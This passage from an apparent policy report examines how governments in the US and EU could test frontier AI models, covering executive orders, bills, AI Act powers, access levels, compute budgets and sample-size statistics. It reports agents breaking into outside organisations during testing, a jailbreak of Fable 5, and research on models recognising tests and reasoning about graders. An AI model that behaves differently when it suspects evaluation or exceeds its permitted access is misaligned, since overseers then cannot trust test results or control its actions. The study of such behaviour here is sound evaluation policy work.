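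CAISI had a benchmark that could have helped settle the dispute. ExploitBench, which it used in its GLM-5.2 report, measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. With some safeguards off, Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Testers could have applied Amazon's technique to Fable 5 and run the same tasks. A score near 40% would have supported Anthropic's claim that the bypass unlocked nothing new, and a score near 57% would have supported the government's alarm. One browser benchmark could not have settled the whole dispute, but a published comparison would have let outsiders judge the order.

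The government also lacked an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began working on one afterwards. A standard written only by the companies might favour them, so a public laboratory would have to help write or at least test it.

There is a case for acting first and testing later. A model with unusual hacking ability was available to very many people, and a mistaken suspension of 18 days does less damage than a serious attack on hospitals or power grids. Bowen and the FDA also acted without proving that a company had lied. But both worked under laws that specified when they could withdraw a product, and both published their reasons. The FDA also gave Chembio three days to respond to its concerns, whereas Anthropic had to stop at once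 after getting a letter that did not explain the danger.

The government therefore had the last of the five steps to enforcement, the power and will to act, but lacked the first, because no rule defined a breach. No one outside the process saw a test that could survive challenge. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear procedures and a basis in technical facts.

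Two weeks after the Fable order, the administration asked OpenAI, without issuing a formal order, to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and the company agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing his customers.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmarks

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to make such decisions more systematic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with three stages:

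1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking ability, and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.
3. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

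All of this is voluntary for the developer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, to the officials the agencies must consult, but it does not name CAISI. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI publicly asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

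Secret benchmarks have an advantage over a published test like the one Volkswagen's cars recognised, because developers cannot prepare a model for tasks they have never seen. The NSA also knows about attack methods and weaknesses that it could not share with readers of a civilian laboratory's publications.

But outsiders cannot tell whether a secret test is any good. The FTC kept a poor cigarette test for decades even though the method was public and scientists criticised it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and its application, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they take no money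 from AI developers and already have secure facilities. NIST would publish the criteria for partners. Someone other than the NSA could then check the test questions without making them public.

The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered model for that reason, although CAISI also tests for such risks.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing a model. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department in effect required a licence for Fable 5. The two documents do not formally conflict, because the order limits only that section and does not affect powers under other laws. A developer can therefore take a model through the voluntary process and still face an export order the next day.

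### Two bills in Congress

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would give the centre a permanent basis in law (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*). The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it. Congress would still have to appropriate the authorised money before any of it could be spent.

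The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, and that stability could help it recruit. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more powers. But developers could still refuse to provide a model. The bill had evidently not become law by November, when the centre still had its $10 million budget. Another Obernolte bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with private audits.

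The American AI Security Act goes much further. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. Before releasing a covered model, and again whenever they changed it substantially, developers would have to let the NSA examine it and explain how they had trained it and tested its safety. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

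| | Executive Order 14409 | AI Security and Innovation Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer provide its model? | No | No | Yes, if the model is covered |
| Which agency has the main role? | NSA | CAISI | NSA |
| How long does the government have? | Up to 30 days | No fixed period | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more |
| Can the agency hold back a release? | No | No | Yes, unless it misses the deadline |

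The American AI Security Act lets a developer release a model if the government does not finish reviewing it in time. The clause protects companies from an agency that is slow or that delays a model for political reasons, a reasonable worry after the Fable order. It also makes the bill's strength depend on testing capacity. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the NSA had to review 20 models a year and each review took one team 45 days. Two teams working year-round could complete 16 reviews, and the other four models would reach the market without a finished review. Releases tend to come in clusters, which would make the shortage worse.

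A deadline also gives developers a reason to stall. CARB spent about four months testing Volkswagen's recalled cars before the company confessed. CARB could wait because Volkswagen could not sell its new diesels without approval. Under a 60-day limit with automatic release, Volkswagen would only have had to keep offering explanations until the time ran out. Congress could reduce this incentive by pausing the deadline whenever a developer withholds information.

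Gottheimer argued on November 17 that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. By then his bill had only been referred to two House committees. It assigns the reviews to the NSA, while Obernolte's bill would give new money to CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. If Congress passed only Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would have to find its own testers quickly or borrow CAISI's, who are too few even for their present work.

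## The European Union: legal powers to test, and the capacity to use them

The American AI Security Act would let a federal agency demand a frontier model, test it and hold back its release. The European Commission has had broadly similar powers since August 2, 2026, when it began enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Within a month its AI Office, which supervises these models, sent AI companies formal questions. By early December there was no public sign that it had tested a model, ordered a change or fined anyone.

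### What the Act allows

Most frontier models fall under the Act's category of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which mainly covers models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

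The Commission can start by demanding documents and information under *Article 91*. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can do this if the company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, or through further technical means, including the source code.

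Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that ignores such a request, breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

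A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. But the EU maximum is based on the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a fast-growing company. If this company's turnover tripled in a year, the maximum fine would be only 1% of its current turnover.

Testing capacity also affects which legal powers the Commission can use. Under Article 93, it may ask a company to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to the much harsher step of a withdrawal. A court would still want to know whether the withdrawal was proportionate, and a test would be the obvious evidence.

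The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the detailed rules on access. Testers may get everything an employee of the company can reach, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company must ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the test. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging, so that it cannot see the testers' questions and train the next version of the model to answer them. No British or American testing body can compel such access.

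When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The company being tested can object to an expert but does not choose one.

Unlike American car law, the Act lets a company release a model without prior approval and normally keep selling it while it argues with the Commission. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the company has broken the law.

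### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and outside scientists find that it refuses far fewer. The case could begin with the AI Act's scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)).

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and its reasons, as Article 90 requires. At least a simple majority of its members must agree (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*), which means 31 of the 60.
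2. The AI Office asks the company for its test questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme.
3. The Commission issues a decision demanding access to the model. It specifies the technical means and a deadline, and requires the company to switch off logging.
4. Testers put 300 new requests to the model, which helps with 15 of them. If it really refused 99% of such requests, a result this bad would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.
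5. The AI Office discusses the result with the company, which may offer to add a new filter. The Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
6. If the offer is inadequate, the Commission requires the company to reduce the risk, or restricts or withdraws the model.
7. If it also wants to impose a fine, it sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

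The panel's vote could be slow, but the AI Office can also open an evaluation on its own initiative.

The company's best defence would be that the 300 new requests were harder than the ones in its own test. To answer this, the testers would first rerun the company's requests on the same version of the model, then add their own. They would need the company's records and enough skill to judge whether the two sets were comparable.

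The implementing regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation. Companies therefore don't have the incentive to stall that a fixed review period would give them, but a company could replace the model before testing is finished. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so it could still punish conduct involving an older version.

### What measured result would prove a breach?

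The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but does not define how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, to make this duty more concrete. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta refused. Each signatory writes its own safety and security framework and largely sets its own risk thresholds. The Code also did not specify how companies should test their systems, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

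A finding by the AI Office could therefore have very different legal value depending on what it contradicts.

| Finding | Likely legal use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company refused to give access | Fine | Showing intent or negligence |
| The company reported false test results | Fine for misleading information | Showing that the two tests are comparable, and that the company was at fault |
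| The model crossed a threshold in the company's framework, and the promised safeguards were missing | Evidence that the company broke its duty to reduce risk | The company wrote the threshold and may have made it vague |
| The company followed its framework, but the model is still dangerous | Demand to reduce the risk | The Act gives no number for a "serious and substantiated concern" |

A laboratory looks most useful for proving that a company's report is false. As in a confirmatory test on a car, the company has made a specific claim, and the regulator only has to show that it is wrong. The AI Office can also choose its questions, so it can make a company commit to figures that the company's framework leaves out.

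The law is least precise about the case that matters most for safety, a dangerous model that complies with its developer's own framework. If the Commission set a minimum for the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards, it would have to defend that figure in court without a number in the Act to support it.

The vague wording also helps, as it did in California's voting machine law, because the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk without showing that the company is at fault. A bad test result is therefore more likely to lead to a corrective measure than to a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects this pattern in the first year, based on how the EU began enforcing its data protection and cybersecurity laws (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)).

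Some of the Code's commitments require no testing. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its risks. An official could verify much of this from an organisation chart and a few meeting minutes. Yet 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). If even a rule about job responsibilities needs that much explanation, companies will have plenty of room to argue about the rules on dangerous abilities. The ambiguity also makes negligence harder to prove.

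### The people available to test

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Other counts differ slightly. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the unit 37 officials. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) says the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same people rather than a second team. None of the counts separates staff who can design and run evaluations from those who handle law and policy. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

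The Commission does not name most of the officials who will investigate companies, following its usual practice for junior staff, so outsiders can't judge their experience. Some of the known recruits are well qualified. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But the AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, plus a tax advantage, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million.

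Senior posts also took a long time to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, noted that the Office still lacked a lead scientific adviser. Applications for that job had closed in December 2024, but Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, took it only around the time enforcement began. His work includes model testing and evaluation (University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

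The Office can partly make up for its small size with outside help. It has hired a consortium of LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, and two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone. They will develop tools for evaluating a model's hacking ability and carry out assessments on demand, but the contract does not cover biological weapons. Consulting firms that sell AI services may also have business with the developers, so the rule on recent contracts matters.

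The scientific panel offers a wider range of skills, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection procedure. They include Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Most work in academia, according to the Commission, so they would have to balance an evaluation with other commitments, as California's voting machine reviewers did.

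Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation mentions the Joint Research Centre, which tests cars for the Commission. For AI, the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on what companies tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In September the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this but would not discuss details such as which versions of their models were involved. It has therefore not shown publicly that it can run a demanding evaluation.

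### What the Office has done since August

The first requests for information went out on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One set asked about security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other dealt with copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

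The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Act lets companies ignore a simple request about some AI systems, but requests about general-purpose models come under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request. A developer that ignored a letter because of its title would therefore be taking a risk.

In October Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing. It sent them after deciding that the companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The subjects Virkkunen mentioned match the August questions on security, so the requests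 and those questions were probably in the same letters.

The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance if the company's answers to an information request under Article 91 are insufficient. The request itself does not imply that the company has broken the law. The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation while it is running, so one may already be under way.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened while the companies were testing models. Most of the Act's duties concern models on the market. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If a court disagreed, the Commission would have little power over models during development, when agents can already do damage.

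The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated in November, mentions the meeting but no alert.

### Does the power work before anyone uses it?

A regulator's power to test a product can influence the company that makes it even if the regulator never runs a test, because a company that expects an inspection has reason to keep better records and test more carefully. AI companies know that the Commission can now demand access to their models and fine them for refusing. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Delescluse said early in 2026 that his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, and could move on to formal requests, access to models, corrective measures and fines if necessary.

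So far the evidence for this effect is thin. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the Commission's powers took effect, so fear of a fine cannot fully explain the offer. OpenAI says it has worked closely with the EU institutions, as a company would whether or not this effect existed. None of the published accounts describes a developer changing or delaying a model because the AI Office might test it.

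The opposite view is that an office with few evaluators must depend on the documents companies send, whatever the law allows. The Office's public actions support this view, since all its known enforcement steps are requests for information. CARB relied on what Audi told it in the same way, and approved engines with defeat devices. A fine for misleading information deters a company only if the company thinks the Office could discover that it was misled.

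The Office can also interview a company's staff, and people with inside knowledge can report violations anonymously through a secure inbox. Neither helps if the company's own evaluations were too weak to find the danger.

The Office also wants to make better use of evaluators from outside the companies. In July 2026 it proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence, as discussed in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence, which is hard to achieve if the developer also chooses and pays the evaluator. The Office would still need to occasionally recheck evaluators with good scores, as with Gujarat's certified auditors.

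A workshop in January 2027 will consider embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the open questions include who should grade these evaluators, what they may publish and when a company may redact their findings. If a company could redact the findings freely, they would be of little use to a regulator unless the AI Office also received the unredacted report.

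Both views are partly right, because the threat of a test works only while companies believe the Office could carry one out. The Office does not need a staff like AISI's to convince them. Because there are only a few frontier developers, one thorough evaluation at an unpredictable time would give all of them a reason to check their own figures. The Office's 40 or so safety staff, with the panel and contractors, could probably carry out such an evaluation of hacking ability, for which the Office already has a contract. They could not test every major release, and in a dispute over a model's refusal to help with biological weapons, they would first have to find evaluators as skilled as the company's own.

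## What a government laboratory needs to match the companies' evaluators

A company's evaluators can test unfinished versions of a model, study its internal workings and read the records of earlier tests. To contradict them, a government laboratory needs comparable access, computing power, time and staff. It does not have to match the company in everything, because the company's tests have weaknesses, and the laboratory can check for many of these with few resources.

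### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send requests to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal signals and lets testers train it further. White-box access gives testers full access to the internals. The table divides these levels more finely and adds access to the company's records, which the paper treats separately.

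| What the tester gets | Level | Claim the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Black-box | The product on sale refuses dangerous requests |
| Version with safeguards removed | Black-box | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Visible reasoning | Black-box | The model failed a task because it could not do it, and was not refusing or holding back |
| Further training | Grey-box | The ability stays out of reach even if someone retrains the model |
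| Weights and internal signals | White-box | The model has no hidden abilities and behaves the same when it does not suspect a test |
| Internal records | Separate | The company reported all its results, for the version it released |

Testers need more than one kind of access to check many safety claims, because they have to turn the safeguards off to measure an ability and leave them on to see whether the safeguards hold. Being able to train the model further matters most when customers can download or retrain it, since a customer could bring back an ability the company had suppressed.

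A regulator with access to a company's records can verify what an outside evaluator may have to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. A government laboratory with the internal reports could have compared the two sets of results itself.

Access to the weights carries a risk of theft. Testers can reduce this risk by working through an interface to the company's servers, or at the company's offices. But the company may then be able to watch the tests, which is why the EU's rules let the Commission have the company switch off logging. Some tests also use government secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the government needs its own highly secure computers for such tests, citing those on nuclear weapons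 design as an example.

### A small budget makes a model look weak

AISI has measured how much a test result depends on the computing budget. It gave models hacking tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, and estimated the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called its "80% time horizon". Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

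Suppose a law required extra security for any model with a time horizon above eight hours. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller budget would exempt a model that would be covered if tested with the larger one. The company would have a strong incentive to defend the cheaper test, so the law or its technical rules would have to specify the budget.

The error also grows as models improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. AISI's estimate of progress in hacking over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A regulator that kept an old token cap for consistency would fall further behind each year, much as the FTC did with its smoking machine.

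Tools and procedure matter as well as tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's testers got better results from the models. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the model replaced the earlier steps with a summary and carried on. It could also submit an answer up to 999 times. In the hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but less realistic for a novice following a model's advice on growing a virus.

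More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, found that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that AI agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains eventually shrank. Testers can therefore raise the budget until the score levels off. If the score is still rising when they stop, they should report it as a minimum.

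Testing AI systems on short tasks is affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, running all 71 tasks in AISI's hacking set five times would cost about $3,600. Even a poorly funded laboratory can afford that, but it also needs people who can build the tasks and interpret the results.

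A laboratory also needs far fewer chips than a developer. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 model. Security is the expensive part, because the cluster has to withstand attacks by foreign governments.

### A week to test, a new model every month

The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that went wrong.

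McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, counting only those that AISI used in its study. One team spending 20 business days on each model would need 48 weeks of the year to test them all. Two of the models came out in November, two in December and two in February, so a single team would have had to skip some or rush.

A longer testing window causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model during those four weeks. A short final check of the finished model would partly solve this, provided the testers had already done the slow work on earlier versions. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for large jumps in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result, and accept lighter access for minor updates. A laboratory could ration its time in the same way.

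### Paying and keeping the testers

Technical staff at the top AI companies can earn at least eight times what the EU's AI Office offers, and no government is likely to close that gap. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit experts for "tours of duty" (temporary government jobs), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

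Temporary posts would bring in people who know how the companies work. But a tester who expects to return to a company in two years has a reason not to offend it. A waiting period before testers may work for a company they have tested would reduce this conflict of interest, though it would also put off some recruits.

AISI has built a strong team without matching company pay, but it has far more money than CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes expanding CAISI to 80 to 150 technical staff, with an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. That is about $800,000 to $1 million per technical employee, including computing and support. At that rate, the $20 million a year in Representative Obernolte's bill would pay for about 20 to 25 technical staff.

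### Models that recognise a test

A laboratory with all of this could still get a misleading result, because many models can tell a test from real use. OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that signs that a model recognized it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one experimental OpenAI training run.

Newer work suggests that the ability to recognize tests is widespread. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study did better than its predecessors.

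These models were deliberately looking for tests. A model at work may never consider whether it is being tested, so the result shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do. Models' internal signals give some evidence of how often. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that these signals suggested models recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a widely used programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

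Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, according to a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic noted that suspecting a test may be one way the model spots a malicious request, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other research, which found that both the size and the direction of the effect vary between models.

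One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's behaviour because the model seemed to recognise the test. That was honest, but the same reasoning is a problem for a regulator, because a company could use it in court to challenge a finding it disliked.

Company evaluators face the same difficulty, because the model recognises cues in the test regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs included suspicions of being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models. The company also found hints of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.8, and a tendency to reason about how graders would score the model's answers, though with only modest effects on behaviour.

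The companies have two advantages in dealing with models that recognise tests. They can look inside the model, as Anthropic did, and they can compare their tests with records of real conversations. Li and colleagues found that such comparisons can mislead if the real conversations come from another company's model, because each model has a recognisable style. A state laboratory therefore needs both the model and samples of its real use, with personal details removed. The laboratory could then measure how easily the model recognises each test and discard the most obvious ones.

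### Running out of hard tasks

A test also stops being useful when models can solve nearly everything in it. METR's main set has 228 tasks, and only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model solved four of those five, its true success rate on such long tasks could be from about 28% to 99%. Two models have already solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation.

Companies also run out of tasks hard enough to test their models, and a task that takes an expert several days is slow to build and check. But a company can still release its model with a note that the tests have reached their limit, while a regulator that must prove the model crossed a threshold can't do so if the hardest tasks fall below it. Paying for harder tasks before they are needed would therefore be one of the more useful ways for a government to spend a larger budget.

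### How many runs prove a breach?

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when first tested on The Last Ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

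If a law restricted any model that completed this attack more than half the time, neither result would show whether the law applied to the model. However, a small test can be enough when the outcome is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least 74%.

Proving that something almost never happens takes far more runs. If a model's safeguards fail with probability *p* on each request, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs

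*(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 2,995.*

So it takes about 3,000 runs without a single failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

The burden of proof therefore affects how much testing a law requires. A company that must show its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 has to pay for the 3,000 runs, while a regulator that must show the rate is above 1 in 1,000 needs only two failures in 350 runs. A 350-run test has an 87% chance of catching a model that fails once in 100 requests, but only a 16% chance of catching one that fails once in 500. The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise it could keep testing until it saw two failures, and would eventually find almost any model in violation.

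These figures assume that the runs are independent, and in practice they often are not. Three thousand requests might consist of 300 questions, each in ten different wordings. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. If the correlation between wordings of the same question is 0.5, the 3,000 runs carry as much information as

*3,000 ÷ [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5] ≈ 545*

independent ones. With no failures, the tester could then claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 180.

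A low failure rate on randomly chosen requests is also weak evidence that safeguards will stop a determined attacker, who looks for the requests they fail to block. A legal threshold for safeguards would need AISI's measure of expert effort as well. For either measure, the rule should state in advance the model version, tools, budget, number of runs and confidence required, so that companies have less to dispute afterwards.

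Testing against such a threshold is expensive when each run is long. At $168 and 15.4 hours per run, as with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days with 100 copies of the simulation running at once. A well-funded laboratory could do this for a few models a year, but CAISI, with $10 million, could hardly do it at all.

### Checking a sample instead

The laboratory could leave the 3,000 runs to the company and repeat a random 150 of them for about $25,000. If the true failure rate was 1 in 50 rather than the 1 in 1,000 the company claimed, the repeat would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. For a smaller exaggeration, such as a true rate of 1 in 500, the chance would be only 26%. As in Gujarat, the company would not know which results the laboratory would repeat, so it would have to keep honest records of every run.

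A laboratory that works this way can be smaller than the company, as long as it has the right to see the records and use the same version of the model, and enough skill to notice a bad method. It can then spend most of its own effort on questions the company has not asked.

In some areas, governments should be ahead of the companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate. But secrecy can also keep findings from the public. According to the Hindustan Times, analysts told the Wall Street Journal that CAISI would probably stop sharing its findings publicly if security agencies gained more control over it.

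A public laboratory can also run rival companies' models through the same test with safeguards off. Companies seldom get that kind of access to each other's unreleased products. AISI, for example, compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on one simulated network, the kind of comparison neither company could have produced alone.

A government laboratory earns nothing when a model is released, but it may still be under political pressure, since a government can want its national companies to win or want to punish one of them. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish at least a summary of each finding would partly protect the staff.

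### Four ways to build the capacity

The main proposals address different shortages.

| Proposal | What it would add | Must developers provide models? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI (Federation of American Scientists) | Staff, money and a secure computing centre | Not at first; officials would study whether new powers are necessary |
| Larger CAISI (OpenAI) | Permanent status, faster hiring and tests before release | Yes, for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
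| Federally funded research centres | An outside check on the NSA's secret standards | No |
| Shared international testing | Common methods and shared findings | No |

The plan from the Federation of American Scientists deals most directly with staff and computing. The laboratory would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and take at least 18 months to reach full strength. If the government could not build a secure enough computing centre, the laboratory could not hold model weights, which would severely limit its tests, according to the plan. Testers could still do much of the work on the companies' servers, so Congress need not delay hiring until the centre is built.

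OpenAI's plan would give CAISI the right to test AI systems, which it lacks today. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. But CAISI could recommend changes, not block a release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks.

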